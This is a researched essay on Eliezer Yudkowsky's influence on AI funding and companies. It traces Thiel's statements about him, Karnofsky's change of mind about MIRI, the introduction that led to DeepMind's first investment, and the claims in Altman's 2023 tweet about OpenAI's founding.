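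As Thiel's opinion of Yudkowsky has fallen, his claims about Yudkowsky's influence have grown. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, citing reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, describes a private dinner in Los Angeles in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Thiel warned Altman there about the effective altruists on his staff and said, "You don't understand how Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, did not doubt that the conversation happened, but called Thiel's story "paranoid and false" and said it was unrelated to the dismissal.

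In August 2024 Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he didn't like the effective altruists or the Luddites, "but man, I think this time around they are winning the arguments". He expected governments to regulate AI heavily, as they had regulated medicines and nuclear power. He said he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best future Silicon Valley could offer was for people to go to the glue factory like horses. He was praising a whole movement and didn't single out Yudkowsky, but it was still a large concession from an investor who wanted AI to advance.

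The best-known statement comes from four private lectures on the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition takes over the world before its end, that Thiel gave in San Francisco in autumn 2025. Recordings leaked, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes the opening lecture of 15 September from audio obtained by the *Washington Post*. Thiel said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that in this century he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

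Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second lecture Thiel called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government in order to stop science. This made Yudkowsky a follower of the Antichrist, a smaller role than in the opening lecture, where Thiel used him as an example of what the Antichrist would be like.

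The smaller part also appears in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which describes an essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in the religious journal *First Things*. Their Antichrist is a kindly administrator who uses fear of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify control over the whole world. According to Lichtenberg, the essay argues that people like Yudkowsky and Thunberg unknowingly help the Antichrist when they call for treaties and moratoriums.

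Yudkowsky dryly told the *Washington Post* he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's views on AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief. The Nerd Reich reprints his reply in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'*

Apart from the theology, this is much the same argument that Thiel gave Bailey in 2007, when he was arguing against Bill Joy. He thought that nobody could stop a technology everywhere without a world-state, and that such a state would be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's position has changed a good deal more than Thiel's since then. He now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, so Thiel's old objection applies to him.

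### Whether blame is evidence of influence

Thiel's recent statements are hard to attribute to loyalty. They don't justify his old donations either, since the more harm Yudkowsky has done, the worse it looks to have funded his institute. Gizmodo pointed out that if Yudkowsky turned out to be the Antichrist, Thiel would have only himself to blame. Thiel is therefore conceding something when he says that the institute mattered in Silicon Valley or that the people he opposes are winning, and those statements deserve some weight.

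Blame can exaggerate influence just as praise can. Warning Altman that one man has "programmed" his staff is easier than considering the different reasons why hundreds of people who work on AI might worry about it. Many of them could have become worried by reading Bostrom, talking to colleagues or working with AI systems.

Thiel has unusual reason to know this because he studied at Stanford under René Girard, who argued that a community in crisis unites against a single victim and blames that victim for disorder everyone helped cause. According to Girard's theory, outsiders should distrust accusers' claims about a scapegoat's power. The post *EA as Antichrist* presents Girard's ideas as important for understanding Thiel, who started a foundation to spread them.

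Some of Thiel's claims blaming Yudkowsky are more useful as evidence than others. Anyone could test the remark about OpenAI by asking its employees what they had read and when they began to worry. The comparison to the Antichrist is untestable, and it shows that Thiel finds Yudkowsky important enough to attack but little about how many other people Yudkowsky has persuaded.

### Karnofsky accepts the problem before the institute

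Holden Karnofsky first advised donors against the institute and later helped to fund it. He already took AI risk seriously at the start, though short accounts usually describe him as a sceptic who came to believe in it. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he had changed his position, he said he still endorsed all of it.

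In the comments, Karnofsky explained why he didn't want to fund Yudkowsky's institute. One reader suggested that reducing the risk of extinction even slightly would make a charity far more efficient than any charity helping people alive today. Karnofsky thought this came close to "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. He thought it would be foolish to pay just because the promised benefit is huge, when you have no real idea of its probability except that it seems very low.

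In the February 2011 interview, he told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk. But he was "a pretty long way from sold" on their team and their approach. They had no patents or commercial products, and their publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. It also troubled him that AI researchers, who ought to know the subject best, mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them. The staff accepted that this was a fair view for an outsider.

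On the call with Tallinn in May 2011, Karnofsky compared designing safety tools so early to designing Facebook before anybody used the internet. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn's record, Amodei found the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the concepts most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei answered that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

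In the emails that followed, Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a model for the "oracle" he had raised with Tallinn. The user types in a destination, gets a route, and can ask for a different one, but the program doesn't drive the car.

He developed this into an argument for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the critique he posted on LessWrong in May 2012. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent that acts on its own. He also thought an AI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because its designers might have made a mistake they could not test for in advance. He thought the institute's picture of the future depended on more separate assumptions than its supporters realised. The rest of the critique was about the organisation, which he thought had achieved little and overrated its own rationality.

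### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI after the critique. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked whether MIRI's work had any direct impact and whether it was aimed at the right people. One participant gave a reason to study safe designs separately from ordinary AI research. The quickest route to AGI, the participant said, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start.

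The following January, Karnofsky debated Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, about how much extinction should matter to a donor. Karnofsky said he preferred to think about "global catastrophic risks", which include any disaster that does unprecedented damage worldwide (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). He drew a curve of human living standards and power over the environment, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He thought a disaster that stopped this rise might be about as bad as extinction, because nobody knew whether the rise would start again.

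Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity's long-term future was ninety times as important as one with a 1 per cent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but said he saw existential risks as "really low probabilities in general", and guessed that Yudkowsky would call AI a special case. He agreed, though, that self-improving AI could come "out of left field". By then about half of GiveWell's short investigations into possible new causes were about global catastrophic risks, so Karnofsky was already taking such risks seriously, though for his own reasons.

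Over the next two years he changed his mind about AI's importance. He described the change in a September 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. He had come to take the risks from advanced AI much more seriously, and to think better of the effective altruists who had pressed the subject on him. Conversations with AI researchers had helped, because he had long suspected that they had good answers to the arguments about AI risk and found that they did not. In 2011 he had told the institute that the researchers' indifference was one of his main reasons for doubt. He credits a community and a body of argument in which Yudkowsky was prominent, but he doesn't describe a personal conversion like Tallinn's.

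Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in the same year. In its published explanation, it expressed strong reservations about MIRI's technical research, and compared the papers its advisers had reviewed to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It paid anyway, partly because its judgement of the research might be wrong and the money might draw more technical people into the field. It also thought MIRI had done good largely separate from its published research, by being among the first to set out in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values.

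The next year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and this time the research counted for more. An outside machine learning expert had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Yudkowsky did not co-write that paper. The 2016 explanation is therefore better evidence for crediting him than the larger grant is, because it credits the early work of describing the problem, much of which he did himself. Tallinn had made the same distinction between the problem and the research in 2011.

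### Comparing the donors

| Donor | What he says he learned | What he paid for | What happened to the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | That AI might improve itself rapidly and would not be safe by default | The institute, then many other groups working on AI safety | He still gives it, although he now takes other dangers seriously too |
| Thiel | In 2007, that the institute's problem was important and neglected; he describes no change of mind | A group that hoped to build AGI and make it friendly | He still thinks Yudkowsky influential, but now blames him for it |
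| Karnofsky | That AI risk deserved serious attention, and later that it was a leading cause | General support for MIRI through Open Philanthropy, at first despite doubts about its research | It grew after years of open disagreement |

The credit Karnofsky gave Yudkowsky is probably the hardest to dismiss, because he had already published his objections and had to retract some of them. Thiel gave money earliest, and it may have mattered most to the institute's survival, but his statements are the least informative about whether Yudkowsky persuaded him.

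The three men also influenced one another. When Karnofsky complained in February 2011 that few impressive people endorsed the institute, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably the biggest two. They added that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone who could refute the institute's ideas, and had found no one. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. The two spoke in May, but Karnofsky still published his critique a year later.

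## The claim that he helped DeepMind get funded

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis to Thiel. The reporters spoke with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, but they do not say who told them about the introduction. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind in 2010, and the article gives the sum as £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. That single investment was more than Thiel's foundation gave the institute in all the years up to 2021.

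In a February 2023 post, Altman had already credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. The credit is for introducing Hassabis to Thiel, and all three men should know whether Yudkowsky did so. Hassabis has talked in public about how he won Thiel over, but he describes a year of preparation and a conversation about chess.

### What brought the founders to the Summit

Hassabis and Shane Legg met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME. Hassabis had run a video-game company before he turned to neuroscience. He and Legg wanted to build AGI and founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

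Legg already had ties to Yudkowsky's circle. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, who later directed the Singularity Institute's research, and the two popularised the term "AGI". His 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. So people around the institute knew his work at least two years before he and Hassabis spoke at the August 2010 Summit.

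The fullest history of the company is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, the biography says that Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for seed capital, and that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit. Mallaby was not there. He began the project in late 2022 and interviewed Hassabis in sessions that often lasted two hours.

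Few investors in 2010 would have listened to them. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that the period was a deep "AI winter", when programs could not recognise a photograph of a cat and most people thought a company like DeepMind was nuts. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Ferriss (2026) reads out a passage about David Gammon, an eccentric financier who was the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor. Gammon had unusual reasons for being open to the bet. He told Mallaby that building AGI was really "finding God's algorithm".

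The Summit was therefore an obvious place to go. Its audience took AGI seriously, and Thiel, one of its founders, was rich enough to pay for an attempt.

### From the conference to Thiel's living room

According to *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel. Metz and colleagues mention only Hassabis in this connection, and say he first met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. The two accounts are compatible if Thiel held the party around the time of the Summit.

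Neither account explains what Yudkowsky did. He might have got the founders invited to the party, written to Thiel beforehand, or just introduced them to Thiel there. An invitation to a billionaire's house would have helped two unknown researchers from London a good deal, and much more than an introduction once they were already guests.

Hassabis was 34 and had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the reporters. He said he knew Thiel loved chess and thought the game would be his "unique hook". When he saw a chessboard in Thiel's living room, he realised that his plan might work.

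Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on the *Times* report, recounts what Hassabis told Thiel about chess. He said the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. A bishop can cross the board in one move but stays on squares of one colour. A knight can reach any square and jump over other pieces, but it moves only a short distance at a time. This trade-off gave Hassabis a way to interest Thiel before asking him for money.

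Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day. In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider, Hassabis recalled pitching to Thiel, who "decided to invest within the first meeting". Hassabis presumably meant the next day's meeting rather than the party.

| Step | Who reports it | Was that person present? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg takes Hassabis to the Summit and introduces him to Yudkowsky | *Book Review*, retelling Mallaby | No |
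| Yudkowsky introduces Hassabis, or both men, to Thiel | Metz and colleagues, with no named source; *Book Review*, retelling Mallaby | No |
| Hassabis uses chess to get Thiel's attention | Hassabis, quoted by Metz and colleagues | Yes |
| The three founders meet Thiel the next day | Business Insider, from the *Times* | No, though Hassabis separately recalls his first pitch |
| Founders Fund decides to invest | Mallaby, speaking to Ferriss | No, but he had interviewed Thiel and Hassabis |

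In these accounts, participants describe every step in their own words except the two that involve Yudkowsky. The two reports of the introduction may not be independent, because Mallaby's book came out more than two years after the *Times* article and he could have relied on it. Still, the introduction probably happened, because both the *Times* journalists and Mallaby had talked to Hassabis, and neither the article nor the retelling of the book gives any sign that he disputed it.

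### How Founders Fund came to say yes

Mallaby gives most of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal and became one of the first partners at Founders Fund. Nosek had persuaded the fund to invest in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek "falls in love with Demis", while Thiel was interested but kept his distance.

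The founders insisted on staying in London, which Thiel and the other partners disliked. Nosek promised to fly over for board meetings and kept pressing until the firm agreed. Hassabis's recollection from 2017 is consistent with this. He said that Thiel decided within one meeting, but added that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and that "eventually we convinced him" there were good reasons to be in London. Thiel seems to have liked the idea at once and taken longer to accept the location.

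The firm's rules also helped. Most venture partnerships vote on investments, so a few doubtful partners can block a deal. Thiel thought voting would produce middling companies that nobody objected to, whereas nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. He therefore let individual partners make the investments they believed in. DeepMind, a foreign company with no product and a goal that most experts thought absurd, would have had little chance in a vote.

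Thiel had his own reasons to approve. He told Mallaby that missionary entrepreneurs tend to have one company inside them, and that for Hassabis, that company was one to build AGI. Another review of the biography, LessWrong's *Book review*, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so clearly contrarian.

Mallaby says the first round was $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, and that it bought half the company. That is correct only if the $4 million includes the new money; otherwise the company was worth $6 million after the investment and the firm got a third. The difference between his $2 million and the reporters' $2.25 million could be due to rounding.

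Founders Fund became less keen as the sums grew. Its other partners asked what DeepMind's product would be. Hassabis, who thought AGI would transform every product, took the question as a sign that they did not understand it. Nosek assured him that the firm would lead the third round, but at the last minute it decided only to contribute. According to *Book review*, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. In both accounts he became less willing to fund the company, but they differ on how far he withdrew.

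Thiel's early backing did help DeepMind reach other backers. Metz and colleagues recount that about two years after the first investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested. According to *Book Review*, Musk then bragged about DeepMind to Larry Page of Google, which bought the company for $650 million in 2014.

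If Thiel would not have invested without Yudkowsky's introduction, then the introduction contributed to what followed. But each later step also depended on decisions Yudkowsky had nothing to do with, so his share of the credit gets smaller with each step.

### What Hassabis leaves out

Hassabis does not name Yudkowsky in the remarks that Metz and colleagues and Business Insider quote. That doesn't contradict the claim that Yudkowsky made the introduction, since a founder who is asked how he persuaded an investor will naturally talk about how he did it. The chess story also makes a better anecdote because it has a clever plan that works.

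If Hassabis literally spent a year preparing, though, he started in the summer or autumn of 2009, so he had chosen Thiel as a target soon after meeting Legg and long before the party. Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010 therefore can't have given him the idea of approaching Thiel. Somebody in the institute's circle may have suggested Thiel earlier, perhaps through Legg, but Hassabis doesn't say how he chose Thiel.

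Yudkowsky can't have given Hassabis the ambition to build AGI either. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had been obsessed with building powerful AI since age 17. That would be about 1993, when Yudkowsky was 13 or 14 and had not yet published "Staring into the Singularity".

Metz and colleagues write that all three DeepMind founders were connected to Yudkowsky, and that they believed their understanding of AI's risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told the reporters that he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to stop it. The founders may well have taken some of their concern from Yudkowsky's circle, though Metz and colleagues do not trace it to anything he wrote or said. Legg's history suggests that the concern predated the Summit.

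### Legg's forecast, his ambition and his worry

Legg credits his best-known prediction, a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, to Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME that he first made the estimate more than twenty years earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Legg explained his reasoning in 2023 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Around 2001, Kurzweil's book persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use the additional computing power and data would become steadily more valuable, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable, which would attract more investment in all three. Legg then extended the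 trends and worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening around then.

This argument is about when AI will arrive and doesn't imply that AI will be dangerous. To be worried by the forecast, Legg also needed a reason to think that a very capable machine might pursue goals that harm people. Yudkowsky had been writing about that possibility since the early 2000s. He also expected rapid self-improvement, which Legg's forecast does not require.

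The ambition came partly from Legg's forecast, which TIME reports he took seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal intelligent agent. One part of AIXI predicts what comes next in any sequence of data as well as any method could, and the other searches for the actions that will bring the most reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Legg concluded from it that building a very good predictor would solve much of the problem of general intelligence. He told Patel that large language models, which learn by predicting text, had borne this out.

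By 2009 all three were in place. That year Legg gave a lecture that Mallaby credits with causing DeepMind's founding. Mallaby, who has watched a recording of it, told Ferriss that Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that it might do things people could not control. Someone in the audience said he had offered no remedy and asked how to stop it. Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby interpreted the giggle as a natural reaction to something too absurd to absorb, not as a sign that Legg was joking about the danger.

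In 2023 Legg said he had worried about the safety of AGI "well before DeepMind". He had also known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and discussed the subject with him on and off, so Yudkowsky was not the only person who could have sustained that worry. The worry influenced what Legg did later, but slowly. He told Patel that DeepMind had always had a safety group, yet its first safety hire came only in about 2013. That researcher was willing to work on safety only part-time because he feared it would damage his career.

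Legg's 2011 interview with LessWrong shows how much of Yudkowsky's view he shared a year after the Thiel deal. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease, and put the chance that human-level AI would soon lead to extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

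But Legg disagreed about how AI would develop and what to do about it. He thought a team of humans would probably scale a human-level AI up to something significantly more capable before the machine started improving itself. The improvement might then be very fast, or the limits on efficient computation might make it impossible. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should prove an AI friendly before building AGI, Legg said there was a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He thought abstract analysis done in advance would be "very shaky". This was close to what Karnofsky was telling the Singularity Institute that year, and it is also a reason to start a company that builds AGI.

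Legg can truthfully credit Kurzweil with his forecast and Hutter with much of his theory of intelligence, and still owe some of his worry to Yudkowsky. He does not mention Yudkowsky in the remarks TIME quotes, in his conversation with Patel or in his LessWrong answers. But he doesn't say in any of them who first made him worry, so his silence is very weak evidence about whether he would credit Yudkowsky.

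### Tallinn's one per cent

Some accounts of DeepMind's early funding name Jaan Tallinn alongside Thiel. If Tallinn had helped to start the company, Yudkowsky's claim would be stronger, because Tallinn says Yudkowsky brought him into the subject. In 2025 Tallinn corrected an online post that said he and Thiel had funded DeepMind. He wrote that he had not taken part in the first round, but that his investment fund had joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He called the original sentence "moderately misleading", and its author changed it.

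At the price Google paid, 1 per cent of DeepMind would have been worth about $6.5 million, a good return on an investment that played a minor part in the company's finances. The correction also fits Tallinn's recollection that he had known Hassabis only since about 2011. Thiel had already invested in DeepMind by then.

### What difference the introduction made

Hassabis and Legg could have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. Both spoke at the Summit, Legg knew Goertzel, and Hassabis had been planning his approach for months. Any of the institute's staff could have introduced them to Thiel. They could also have reached Founders Fund through Nosek, who was looking for a company like theirs, although Mallaby did not tell Ferriss how Nosek and Hassabis first met.

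The founders would have had more trouble replacing the Summit than the introduction. It gave them a reason to be in San Francisco, an audience that did not laugh at AGI, and a link to one of the few investors who might pay for it. Gammon might eventually have invested, but if he had been their best prospect until then, they could have spent another year looking. The search would have been easier by late 2012. Metz and colleagues describe how a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that autumn what neural networks could do, and how Google soon paid $44 million to hire all three. If DeepMind had raised no money until then, it would have started about two years late and competed with much richer companies for the same researchers.

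The institute therefore has a better claim to credit for DeepMind's funding than Yudkowsky does personally, even if he made the introduction as the journalists report. He deserves some of the institute's credit as a co-founder, but other people organised the conference and Thiel helped fund the institute.

Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction are also unclear. He may have wanted to help start an AGI company, to put a donor in touch with researchers who took the danger seriously, or just to be polite to two speakers. Six months later the institute's staff were wary even of publishing AGI research, so they are unlikely to have seen a new AGI company as entirely good news.

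When Patel asked where AI would be without DeepMind, Legg said the company had probably sped things up and that its victory at the board game Go had changed some people's minds. But DeepMind had no part in ImageNet, the image-recognition project that drew so much investment into the field, and Legg thought a lot of the progress "would have happened before too long anyway".

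## Sam Altman's 2023 remark, claim by claim

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." As examples, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "certainly" got "many of us" interested in AGI, had "helped deepmind get funded" when the subject was still "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas respectable people would discuss), and "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), a newsletter item from later that month, reproduces the whole post.

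In a follow-up, Altman wrote of Yudkowsky that "it is possible at some point he will deserve the nobel peace prize" for accelerating AGI. He added that he still thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were probably the safest combination. Here, "timelines" means the time left until AGI arrives, and "takeoff" means the period in which the first AGI gives way to much more powerful systems.

In his first sentence, Altman makes a claim about the speed of AGI development. This is a much stronger claim than the one about interest that follows, because Yudkowsky could have interested thousands of people in AGI without bringing it any closer. Altman marked the first claim as an opinion with "IMO" ("in my opinion") but opened the second sentence with "certainly", so he was evidently more confident of his examples than of the conclusion he drew from them.

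### Between ChatGPT and a party photograph

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine weeks before the post. More than a million people signed up within five days, and *Fortune* compared the launch to Netscape Navigator's, the browser that brought the general public to the web. In January 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the bad outcome for AI was "lights out for all of us", a remark Capital Brief later included in a collection of his warnings. On the day of the post, *Forbes* published an interview in which he said he could imagine AGI breaking capitalism.

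Yudkowsky had been attacking OpenAI in public for some time. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had damaged humanity's chances of survival so badly that nothing else Elon Musk had done could make up for it. He thought the people working towards AGI had begun to cooperate before 2015, and that Musk, who co-founded the company with Altman, had wrecked this by making everyone care about who would own the technology.

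On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky wrote to Altman on Twitter, "So far as I can remember, we've never met." He added that he was curious which other heroes Altman had in mind. Altman had apparently just mentioned heroes, and Yudkowsky, perhaps jokingly, counted himself among them. If his memory was right, any influence he had on Altman's decision to start OpenAI in 2015 must have come through his writing or through other people.

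Later in February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and explained why he expected AI to kill everyone. He told TIME (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" but that people listened. The same week as the podcast, about three weeks after his post, Altman published a badly lit selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, Musk's former partner. Smoking Robot wondered whether the picture was real. TIME treated it as genuine and called Altman and Yudkowsky an unlikely pair.

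### Four claims in two sentences

| Altman's words | Kind of credit | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" | Causing | Nobody from memory, since it compares Yudkowsky with everyone who has worked on AI |
| "got many of us interested in AGI" | Persuading | Each of the people Altman meant, including Altman |
| "helped deepmind get funded" | Connecting | Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind's founders |
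| "was critical in the decision to start openai" | Causing, through persuading | OpenAI's founders, as far as their own reasons go |

Altman didn't say whom he meant by "us". If he meant the founders of OpenAI, the claim can't apply equally to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who became the company's chief scientist, was one of the two students who worked with Geoffrey Hinton on the 2012 image-recognition paper, and he trained in the academic research community that mostly ignored the Singularity Institute. If Altman meant the heads of AI companies in general, Shane Legg doesn't fit easily, because he traces his expectation of AGI to Ray Kurzweil. Altman presumably included himself in "many of us", though, and he can speak for himself.

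Altman's claim about DeepMind was secondhand. Yudkowsky probably introduced Demis Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, but none of the accounts places Altman there. He could easily have heard about it from Thiel, his mentor, who supplied most of the money for Altman's first investment fund, set up in 2012. The claim may therefore be well informed, but it is not independent of what Thiel and DeepMind's founders remember.

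The word "critical" in the last claim could mean "very important" or "necessary". If Altman meant "necessary", he was claiming that the decision wouldn't have been made without Yudkowsky, which no one can settle from memory. The weaker meaning is easier to check, because if Yudkowsky was very important to the decision, the founders ought to have mentioned him or his arguments in what they wrote while they were making it.

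### What Altman wrote before OpenAI

Altman's blog shows how his opinion of AI changed in the two years before OpenAI's founding. In a February 2014 post titled "AI", he named artificial intelligence as the trend that people in technology were probably wrong to ignore. He thought it likely wouldn't work, as he would say of any new technology, but that most people were far too pessimistic about its chances. He noted that several private or recently acquired companies were making progress towards AGI, very likely thinking of DeepMind, which Google had bought the month before. The researcher he named was Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google. He wrote about creativity and the division of labour between people and machines, but did not mention Yudkowsky or the risk of extinction.

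A year later, Altman was frightened of superhuman machine intelligence. He began "Machine intelligence, part 1", published on 25 February 2015, by calling it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, as the best thing he had seen on the subject, but did not recommend anything by Yudkowsky.

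Yudkowsky had nevertheless been making the post's argument for years. Altman wrote that a machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone. It would more likely be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because almost any goal can use the resources that people live on. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2008, when he wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate you but could still find a use for your atoms.

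Altman may have picked this up from Bostrom, who drew on Yudkowsky's work and cited him. Bostrom took from him, for example, the idea that a village idiot and Einstein would be almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, though people tend to put them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought an AI that had taken years to reach the idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards and surprise everyone. Anyone who learned about AI risk from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was learning partly from Yudkowsky, even if they didn't notice his name.

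Altman's acknowledgements contain a more direct link. His March 2015 post, "part 2", proposed that governments regulate the technology. At the end, he thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, who had debated Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky the year before. He singled out Dario Amodei for special thanks. Amodei had criticised MIRI's ideas on the 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn, so he was not a follower of Yudkowsky, but he had known MIRI's arguments for at least four years.

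Three months before Altman proposed the company that became OpenAI, Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, was reading Altman's drafts on AI risk. This is the best evidence from the time that Altman was in touch with Yudkowsky's circle. It doesn't show what Muehlhauser told Altman or whether Altman changed anything as a result.

### What Altman told Musk

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, and the litigation made many of the founders' emails public. In the earliest important one, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it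 could recruit many of the top 50 researchers, and that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman sent a fuller plan a month later. The mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He wanted safety to be a first-class requirement. He proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy's grants. Neither email mentions Yudkowsky, MIRI or Bostrom.

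The reason Altman gave Musk for starting OpenAI was competition with Google, which was also the usual explanation in later years. On the same day as Altman's post about Yudkowsky, Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman and early investors including Musk and Thiel had "set out to counter Google's growing hegemony" in AI after Google bought DeepMind. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of betraying the company's purpose but gave the same account of how it began. According to the complaint, Altman had proposed a nonprofit laboratory that would try to catch up with Google in the race for AGI but be its opposite in every other way. Because the two men agreed on this even as opponents in court, it is the best-supported explanation of the founding.

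Google's lead mattered so much only to people who thought AGI was both possible and dangerous, so fear of AI still had to come first. In his May email, Altman first considers whether humanity could avoid AI altogether, then decides that somebody trustworthy should win the race. Thiel had reasoned the same way in his 2007 interview with Ronald Bailey. Yudkowsky could have contributed a great deal to the first step and nothing to the second. He now wants governments to stop AI development, which Altman dismissed as almost certainly impossible.

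The emails were also part of Altman's pitch to Musk for money and support. Musk was already worried about Google and didn't need Altman to suggest reading. Lawyers later chose messages that were relevant to what the founders had promised one another, and neither side had much reason to look for evidence of who had influenced Altman's thinking in 2014. Yudkowsky's absence from these emails is therefore only modest evidence against the claim that he was critical to the decision.

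OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 also does not mention Yudkowsky. It describes how much human-level AI could help or harm society and argues that a leading research institution should put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI named several advisers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the computing pioneer Alan Kay, but none from MIRI. Altman said at the time that concern about existential risk was part of the motive. He also argued that sharing the technology widely would make it safer because many well-meaning users could restrain a few bad ones.

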